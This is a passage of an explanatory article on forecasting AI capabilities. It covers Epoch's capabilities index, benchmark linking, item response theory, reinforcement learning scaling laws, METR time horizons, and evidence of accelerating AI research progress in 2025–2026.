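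Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and rates only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. A score means nothing by itself, but a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch released the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

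### How a scale connects tests that different models took

Linking places scores from two benchmarks on a common scale, and it requires some models that were tested on both. Suppose model A scored 60% on an old benchmark, model C scored 30% on a new one, and neither was tested on the other benchmark. Model B was tested on both and scored 90% on the old one and 10% on the new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 4, the formula puts B 0.55 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 0.55 units below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 1.10 units harder. This places model C 0.79 units ahead of model A, or about 17 months of progress.

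This comparison depends entirely on model B, the only model scored on both benchmarks. If bad luck or a poor scaffold had lowered B's score on the new benchmark from 10% to 5%, the new benchmark would seem harder, and C's lead would grow from 17 months to 21. Every other model scored only on the new benchmark would also move up by four months. With 20 shared models, most such errors would cancel out. We also can't tell from one shared model whether the two slopes are equal, as this example assumed.

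Some pairs of benchmarks in the index have many models in common, while others have few. Ho and colleagues had scores for about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because almost every model scores near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks. If so, a forecaster who relied on their estimates would predict progress on the new benchmarks later than it actually happens.

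The overall trend seems less fragile. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random share of the benchmarks, the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. They also found that models did slightly better on benchmarks that major developers report in their announcements than on benchmarks that no major developer reports. The difference was 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress, and could easily be due to chance.

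The single capability score also predicts other measurements fairly well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known METR time horizons to relate the score to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the relationship on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software work as METR does, predicted the held-out models' horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have, possibly because performance on it varies so much between developers. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which uses images.

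### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Ruan and colleagues wanted a scaling law that covers many families of models at once, despite their different training recipes. They assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, and that ability determines scores in the same way for all of them:

$$S_m = \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$$

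Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is training compute, and θ<sub>f</sub> and ν<sub>f</sub> describe the efficiency of family *f*. The second equation has no term for the family, and *S<sub>m</sub>* now stands for all three principal components, each with its own weight in β. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

To test the second equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute, even though many of the smaller models did barely better than chance. Part of the reason is that a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump with only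 a few models spread over a large range of sizes, but becomes visible with dozens of models.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence than a test on old data because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from those of less capable models, but this is weaker evidence because the test sets contained only GPT-4 and, on one of the benchmarks, Claude 2.

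All of these predictions start from the new model's own scores on easier benchmarks. A developer can use them to estimate how a finished model will do on a hard test that nobody has run yet, but not what a model will score next year. For that, a forecaster also has to predict *S<sub>m</sub>* from compute or the date. Another reason for caution is that training models on the kind of task in a test can make their scores look more predictable, according to research by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

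Average scores tend to be easier to predict than scores on single tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen found in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) that compute predicted the combined score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on its individual tasks. This could happen if the errors on different tasks are partly independent, because they would then partly cancel in the average. If 100 tasks had independent errors of the same size, the error in their average would be a tenth as large. In practice the improvement is smaller, because a new training method or a better scaffold can raise many scores at once.

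### Six methods on the same data

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast a benchmark score. Each uses either training compute or release date to predict the score, either directly or through an intermediate measure, which is the Elo rating or the first principal component. The two-step methods use a straight line to relate compute or date to the intermediate measure, and a sigmoid to relate that measure to the score. The sigmoid uses all the models, but the straight line uses only those that set records, because the aim is to forecast the best available model.

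Pimpale and colleagues used the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks, including a set of difficult math problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about the same size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. This procedure, called an expanding-window back-test, imitates a forecaster who makes a new prediction every few months using all the data so far.

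The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points. It is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more than small ones.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In forecasts from release dates, using the principal component as an intermediate measure of latent ability cut the error by about a third, from 12.5 points to 8.2. In forecasts from compute, the principal component helped only a little, and using the Elo rating instead made the error much larger.

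Release dates may have predicted scores better than compute did because the compute figures covered only pretraining. Release dates also reflect improvements from post-training and from the computation that models use while answering.

Dates have an advantage only for record-setting models. When Pimpale and colleagues fitted scores directly to each measure for all the models, dates did worst, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo ratings and 6.8 for the principal component. Many models are small or cheap by design, and a late release date is little help in predicting their scores. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that ranking systems by release date put only 64% of pairs in the right order on a benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that had the systems' names got 77% to 80%.

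The 6.8-point error was measured with each new model's true principal component, computed from its scores on the other five benchmarks. So even a forecaster who knew a future model's general ability exactly would miss its score on a single benchmark by about seven points. That part of the error comes from noise and from strengths and weaknesses that one number can't represent, so a better theory of scaling that predicted only general ability wouldn't remove it.

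The differences between the best methods are small, and few models set records, so the ranking could easily change with more data. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and even a simple method can be quite accurate over that time. None of the six methods was a naive rule, such as predicting that the best score will stay the same, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the short periods.

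Ho and colleagues ran a longer back-test on their own scale. They extended the trend in the best models' capability from the start of September 2024, and the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and every model that set a record after that was a reasoning model. A slight miss under those conditions is a fairly good result, but it is a single test. Epoch AI refits its whole index whenever new scores arrive, so the values for old models can shift even if nobody has tested them again. A fair back-test therefore has to use the index as it would have looked on the forecast date.

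### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, METR's test of machine learning research. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with, and 1 is the level of human experts. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They used Elo ratings rather than a principal component because almost every leading model had an Elo rating, but many lacked the scores needed to compute a principal component.

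The "low-elicitation" forecasts used only results from 17 models run in the researchers' own simple scaffold. The "high-elicitation" forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards. The researchers made no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because they lacked public data. The top scores at the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI, which recorded them to grade a survey of human forecasters.

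| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the result was between the two forecasts, 27 points above the low one and 6 points below the high one. Differences in elicitation are enough to explain the gap between the forecasts, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score alone varied by 29 points between scaffolds. The high forecast was the right one to compare with the top public score, and it did well. It also predicted that a system would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

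The low forecast was too low even for a plain scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, at least 11 points above the forecast for eight months later. The two scaffolds aren't identical, but mini-SWE-agent is hardly more elaborate than the one in the study. Some of the 27-point miss therefore came from models improving faster than forecast, rather than from better scaffolds.

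Elicitation is harder to blame for the miss on Cybench, because even the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low. However, "high elicitation" involved less effort there than on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues noted that the two Cybench forecasts were close together probably because few people had tried hard to get good scores on it. The high forecast was therefore extrapolated from scores obtained with modest effort. AISI later found that newer models gain more from large token budgets on hacking tasks, so better elicitation could have caused part of this miss as well. Testing this would require running the models from the end of 2025 in the original scaffold, with the original limits.

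The forecasts also gave dates for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and a score of 1 on RE-Bench. Forecast dates for two scores are enough to estimate when the forecast curve would have reached the actual result.

| Forecast | When the result came, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | about 15 months early |
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | about 3 months late |
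| Cybench, low elicitation | about 11 months early |
| Cybench, high elicitation | about 6 months early |
| RE-Bench | about 16 months early |

Pimpale and colleagues were forecasting only 11 months ahead, so errors of 11 to 16 months are very large. On RE-Bench, their best guess was that models would reach the level of human experts in December 2026, but a model passed that level about a year earlier. The 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the true date, but an interval of almost eight years isn't much use for planning.

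None of the three results repeats the setup behind the low forecasts, which limits what one can conclude from the results. The RE-Bench score is for Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. The RE-Bench forecast was based on METR's early results, which METR obtained without much effort on elicitation. The Cybench score comes from runs without hints about the intermediate steps.

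Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they had fitted almost everything to models whose progress came from pretraining, and models trained to reason at length could improve faster. Still, the two high-elicitation forecasts had a typical error of 12 points, not much worse than the same method's 9.5 points in the back-test. The low-elicitation forecasts for the same two benchmarks were both off by 27 points.

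### Seven systems with both numbers

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from training compute but gave up because the public datasets overlapped too little. In a small, single-author audit of 62 systems, he found public estimates of training compute for 43 and METR time horizons for 26. Only seven systems had both.

Few models in the sample had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. All 26 systems with a time horizon were closed, and companies had revealed too little about most closed systems for anyone to estimate their compute. None of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate. A line fitted to the seven systems with both measures can't separate the effect of compute from that of everything else that changed at the same time, because those systems come from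 a short period and weren't chosen to represent different developers or designs.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his record (73%) came from METR's time-horizon program. If METR has misjudged the length of its long tasks, all 52 could be wrong in the same direction, and a statistical model that treats them as independent will give too narrow a range. But the percentage reflects Costa's choices as much as it reflects the field. He picked systems that suited his planned forecast, while Ho and colleagues found 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks.

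His third finding concerns linking. Seven models had time horizons from both METR's first suite and its successor, Time Horizon 1.1. Costa related the two with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = a + \beta \log_2 H_{\text{old}}$$

If β were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor, which would shift forecast dates but leave the doubling time unchanged. Costa estimated β at 1.206, so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR measured with the new suite.

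The 95% interval for β runs from 1.02 to 1.39. A β of 1.02 shortens the old doubling time of 165 days to 162 days, and a β of 1.39 shortens it to 119. Four doublings therefore take 16 to 21 months. All of that uncertainty comes from the link between two versions of the same test.

The reason is the small number of shared models. The standard error of a slope is

$$SE(\beta) = \frac{s_{\text{res}}}{s_x \sqrt{n - 1}}$$

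where *n* is the number of shared models, *s*<sub>x</sub> is how widely their old scores are spread, and *s*<sub>res</sub> is how far the new scores scatter around the line. With seven models, Costa could reliably detect only a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%. To detect a difference of 10%, he would need about 31 models with the same spread. A wider spread would help too. Doubling it reduces the error as much as having about four times as many models, so testing a few very weak and very strong models on both versions is better than testing many similar ones.

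Costa's ordinary regression also treats the old horizons as exact, which they aren't. Independent errors in them would tend to flatten the estimated slope, so the true slope could be higher than 1.206.

Sometimes even the direction of the change depends on the choice of scale. Costa compared six models that had taken both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In percentages, the slope was 1.31, which suggests that the newer test spreads models further apart. In log odds, which the sigmoid formulas in this field use, the slope was 0.98, which suggests a simple shift in difficulty. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer choices, so there may be no single correct way to link the two tests.

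Linking can also rely on shared questions instead of shared models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each question from earlier models, then keeps it fixed when estimating the abilities of later models. It leaves out questions that the three best earlier models all answered correctly, because those can no longer distinguish between strong models. This kind of linking works only if the relative difficulty of the questions stays the same. If answers to some questions leak into the training data of newer models, those questions become easier for these models only, and the method overestimates their abilities.

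### Fitting a model to single questions

The formula behind Epoch AI's index resembles item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists developed for exams. In its usual form, it predicts whether a test taker will answer a particular question correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

θ<sub>i</sub> is the ability of test taker *i*, *b*<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of question *j*, and *a*<sub>j</sub> measures how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. Compared with a plain percentage, this makes better use of which questions a model got right. It also changes what the result means. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same percentage can get different ability estimates. If each answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, but one does better on the questions that separate test takers sharply, the formula ranks it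 higher.

*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same approach to estimate how long tasks would take people, without timing anyone. It estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results and converts this into human working time. Using the best model in each two-month period, it finds that the length of task models complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months. METR's newer suite gave a doubling time of a little over four months for models since 2023. If the shorter doubling time is right, a forecast using the longer one would overestimate the time needed for four doublings by about seven months.

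Such estimates may be less reliable than they look. Psychologists often have thousands of test takers and a few dozen questions, while AI evaluators have far fewer models and often thousands of questions. Many AI models are also closely related, so their abilities form clusters, unlike those of a random sample of people. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting the formulas in 18,000 simulations of such situations, using realistic values from six benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

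This criticism applies less directly to Epoch AI's index, which uses a model's overall score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and only 38 benchmarks, so they had far fewer difficulties to estimate. But because the index uses overall scores, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its questions, even though the questions were the same.

A more detailed model needs more data than exist. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. It also places human groups, from average people to committees of experts, on the same scales. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability model. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each model or human group,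 and repeated runs of the program gave different answers.

The runs agreed on the four abilities only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new version of a model probably improves on the last. The second assumption is risky in a forecast because it builds some of the expected progress into the data. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently from the other six. Only in the majority's solution are the best models already better than the average person at abstract puzzles. Both solutions fit the known scores equally well, but their predicted dates for AI to overtake various groups of people differ by months to years. The researchers have yet to back-test either set of dates.

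## Why has the pace of progress changed, and could theory have foreseen it?

Even perfect measurements of past models aren't enough to predict when the pace of progress will change. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. Someone who knew every score exactly in April 2024 and extended the trend for two years would have forecast a score 14 points too low, a gap equal to 11 months of progress at the new pace. To do better, they would have needed to know how companies were about to change the way they built models.

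### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and two measures that Epoch built, one from math problems and one from the WeirdML benchmark. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to write working machine learning code without outside tools. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

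On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML a single line did best, perhaps because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

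Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. They give similar values for the past six months but different ones for the next three years, so even a good back-test doesn't establish the future rate of progress.

The causes are hard to separate because, within a few months, developers began both to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models do more computation for each answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as its predecessor, o1.

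Companies also had more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster than before.

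### What scaling laws say about reinforcement learning

Since the pretraining laws don't cover reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues proposed a separate law for it about a year after the first reasoning models came out:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R* is the share of problems the model solves after *C* units of reinforcement learning compute. It starts at *R*<sub>0</sub> and approaches a ceiling, *A*. Half of the total gain has occurred when *C* reaches *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

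Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, *B* is 1, and *C*<sub>mid</sub> is 4,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The model reaches 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 16,000 and 58% after 64,000. The first quadrupling of compute adds 12 points and the second adds 6. Any further compute can add only about 2 more in total.

Khatri and colleagues tested the law by training an eight-billion-parameter model on math problems and checking it on 1,000 similar held-out problems. They fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it up to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. These are good predictions, but they cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute, far less than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 did.

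A forecaster can't use a curve like this to predict what the best model will score next year, because the curve applies to one model trained on one set of problems with one recipe, and companies keep changing all three. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Anyone who had fitted a curve before that fix would have taken 52% for the limit. In addition, some recipes that look better at small scale end up worse at large scale.

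Changing the model matters even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, calls model size the most important factor in scaling this kind of training. The larger of Khatri and colleagues' two models needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake the smaller one. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the next base model, its ceiling, and how much compute its developer will spend by a given date. The law doesn't predict any of these, or show how success on math problems translates into success on software tasks that take a person several days.

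### Two forecasts based on reinforcement learning

No law predicts when AI capabilities will arrive, so forecasters have reasoned informally about causes. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thought there was a fairly compelling argument for very fast progress, because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning and models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by about August.

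In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Much of this speedup could have been a one-time jump with o3. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would bring the horizon to two weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

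The eight-hour horizon probably arrived about half a year after August 2025, with Claude Opus 4.6. Greenblatt's revised forecast then turned out too slow. If two weeks means 80 working hours, his forecast implies a horizon of about 15 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, though on a new set of tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 80 hours around May 2027, eight months earlier than he forecast. His first forecast may well have been right about the cause, but he had no way to calculate how quickly the extra training would lengthen horizons.

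The early 2026 forum post that predicted a slowdown based its prediction on the same cause. Reinforcement learning compute can grow very quickly only while it is a small share of the total. DeepSeek, for example, used 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as on pretraining. A developer starting from that ratio can increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it matches pretraining, which takes fewer than two generations at tenfold growth per generation. After that, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than the total compute budget.

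The post's author therefore expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. That would be a 3.3-fold increase per year, but METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase (2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 10). The slowdown hasn't appeared yet, although it could in 2027. The argument about compute budgets may also be correct, with something else keeping the pace up.

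### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

One possible cause of the change in pace is pretraining itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI measured the losses of 13 models on the same text, which came from its own code and was kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

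Reinforcement learning can't explain this, because the losses are for models that haven't undergone it yet. The pretraining scaling law can't easily explain it either, because under that law steady growth in compute makes the loss fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times as fast with the same recipe, the logarithm of compute must grow at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to start growing by a factor of at least 5<sup>7</sup>, or about 78,000, a year. That is impossible, so the recipe must have improved.

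But the conclusion depends on how fast compute grew before. If OpenAI had put most of its new chips into other work and pretraining compute had grown only 1.5-fold a year, the required growth would be 17-fold, which a company could manage for one generation. Someone with the compute figures for all 13 models could settle this with the old formula.

The slow trend before 2026 was also uneven. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop is as large as three and a half years of progress on the fitted line.

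Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He links loss to ability because a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one. Even if the link between loss and ability were exact, the date of these capabilities would depend almost entirely on which rate continues.

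In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's loss curve. He says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That helps a developer about to train a model, but it doesn't predict the next improvement in the training recipe.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI itself may be producing these improvements. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

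The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The main estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. Some are models that Anthropic hasn't released, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders usually can't see such models. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since mentioned an internal model that scores 186.3, while the best public model scores 179.4. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year,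 that gap is nearly three months of progress.

A one-time jump can also look like a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that it also fits a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Which reading is right matters most for forecasts of distant dates.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

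### How much faster would researchers have to work?

One check on the 80% is to ask what it implies about the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency with which developers use that compute. On a logarithmic scale, the growth of the two adds up. If efficiency normally supplies a share *s* of the growth, then doubling total growth with the same compute requires efficiency to improve faster by a factor of

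$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

That is 3 if *s* is one half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, efficiency gains grow with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to get about six to nine times as much done. Cotra allows for a wider range, four to nine, and raises the estimate to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

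Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models speed them up about 12-fold, which is consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. But self-reports like this are weak evidence, as METR has warned. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In Cotra's calculation, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.3, so Kwa's lower bound is far too small to explain a doubling in the pace of progress.

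OpenAI's data also raise doubts about whether AI is doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, since one would expect a similar effect at OpenAI. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) notes that OpenAI researchers used about ten times as many tokens for coding as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher hardly grew. This isn't decisive, because a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments while AI helps researchers choose better ones.

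In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. Each company's models sped up once, to about twice their earlier rate of improvement, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Perhaps Anthropic's speedup is also just the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

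This explanation is simple, and if it is right, further acceleration is less likely. It fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It doesn't account for the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, though OpenAI is a different company. METR has seen Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and compute, which could be used to test the explanation, but they aren't public.

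### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a causal model of this process, in which better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%. Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, even the forecasters who had thought most about this cause underestimated it.

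The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

They reached their estimate partly by running the old model many times and keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 made the date later, because the remaining runs had slower growth in the speedup than most of the original set. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

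Lifland and colleagues say the model was wrong but that they couldn't establish why. This makes the February date hard to trust, since it comes from the few runs in which that model happened to match one new observation. The observation is also uncertain. If the total speedup were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, close to what Greenblatt had expected.

### Could the acceleration be an artifact?

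All of this assumes that the pace really changed. If capability has no natural unit, as Lewis argues, a steady improvement can look like an acceleration on one scale and a slowdown on another. A time horizon doubles whether it grows from 6 to 12 minutes or from 6 to 12 hours, but the second increase adds 60 times as many hours. Epoch's index uses benchmark scores instead of hours, but it relies on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. If they don't, equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability.

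The choice of scale can't explain everything, however. Suppose *x* is a model's score on one scale and *y* = *f*(*x*) is its score on another, where *f* is smooth and increasing. The rates of progress on the two scales are related by

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

If the pace of progress on the first scale suddenly doubles, *x* and *f*′(*x*) are the same just before and just after, so the pace on the second scale also doubles. Stretching a scale can therefore turn a straight line into a gradual curve, but it can't create a sharp corner. This is only a partial defense of the finding, because Epoch's data also fit several smooth curves.

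The choice of benchmarks could create a sudden change in the measured pace of progress. People design benchmarks to separate the best current models, and many recent ones test math and programming, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well. If evaluators switched to such tests just as developers began to train for them, scores on several benchmarks could start rising faster at the same time without a matching change in general ability.

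The best way to check whether the pace changed is to compare measures with different weaknesses. Epoch AI dates the change in its index to April 2024 and the change in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| WeirdML | no change found | – |
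| Revenue of leading companies | gradually, 2024 to 2026 | 1.8, on a logarithmic scale |
| Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both suggest that progress accelerated in 2024, but both rely heavily on software tasks and could share a bias. WeirdML, the measure furthest from what developers train for, shows no change in pace. Pretraining loss can't resolve the disagreement because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Revenue provides evidence independent of benchmarks, but it is also affected by prices, sales and the mix of companies.

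The evidence for the acceleration since late 2025 is better. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed text, which requires no judgment about which tasks are hard. That loss began to fall faster within months of the change in Anthropic's scores. The text is code, and if AI wrote some of it, newer models might predict it better for reasons unrelated to general ability. But that flaw would have nothing to do with how Anthropic's index combines benchmarks.

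The two measures agree much less about the size of the change. A sevenfold speedup in loss and a 1.9-fold speedup in AECI could describe the same improvement, since nobody has a formula that converts one into the other.

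## How accurate have human forecasters been, and what caused their errors?

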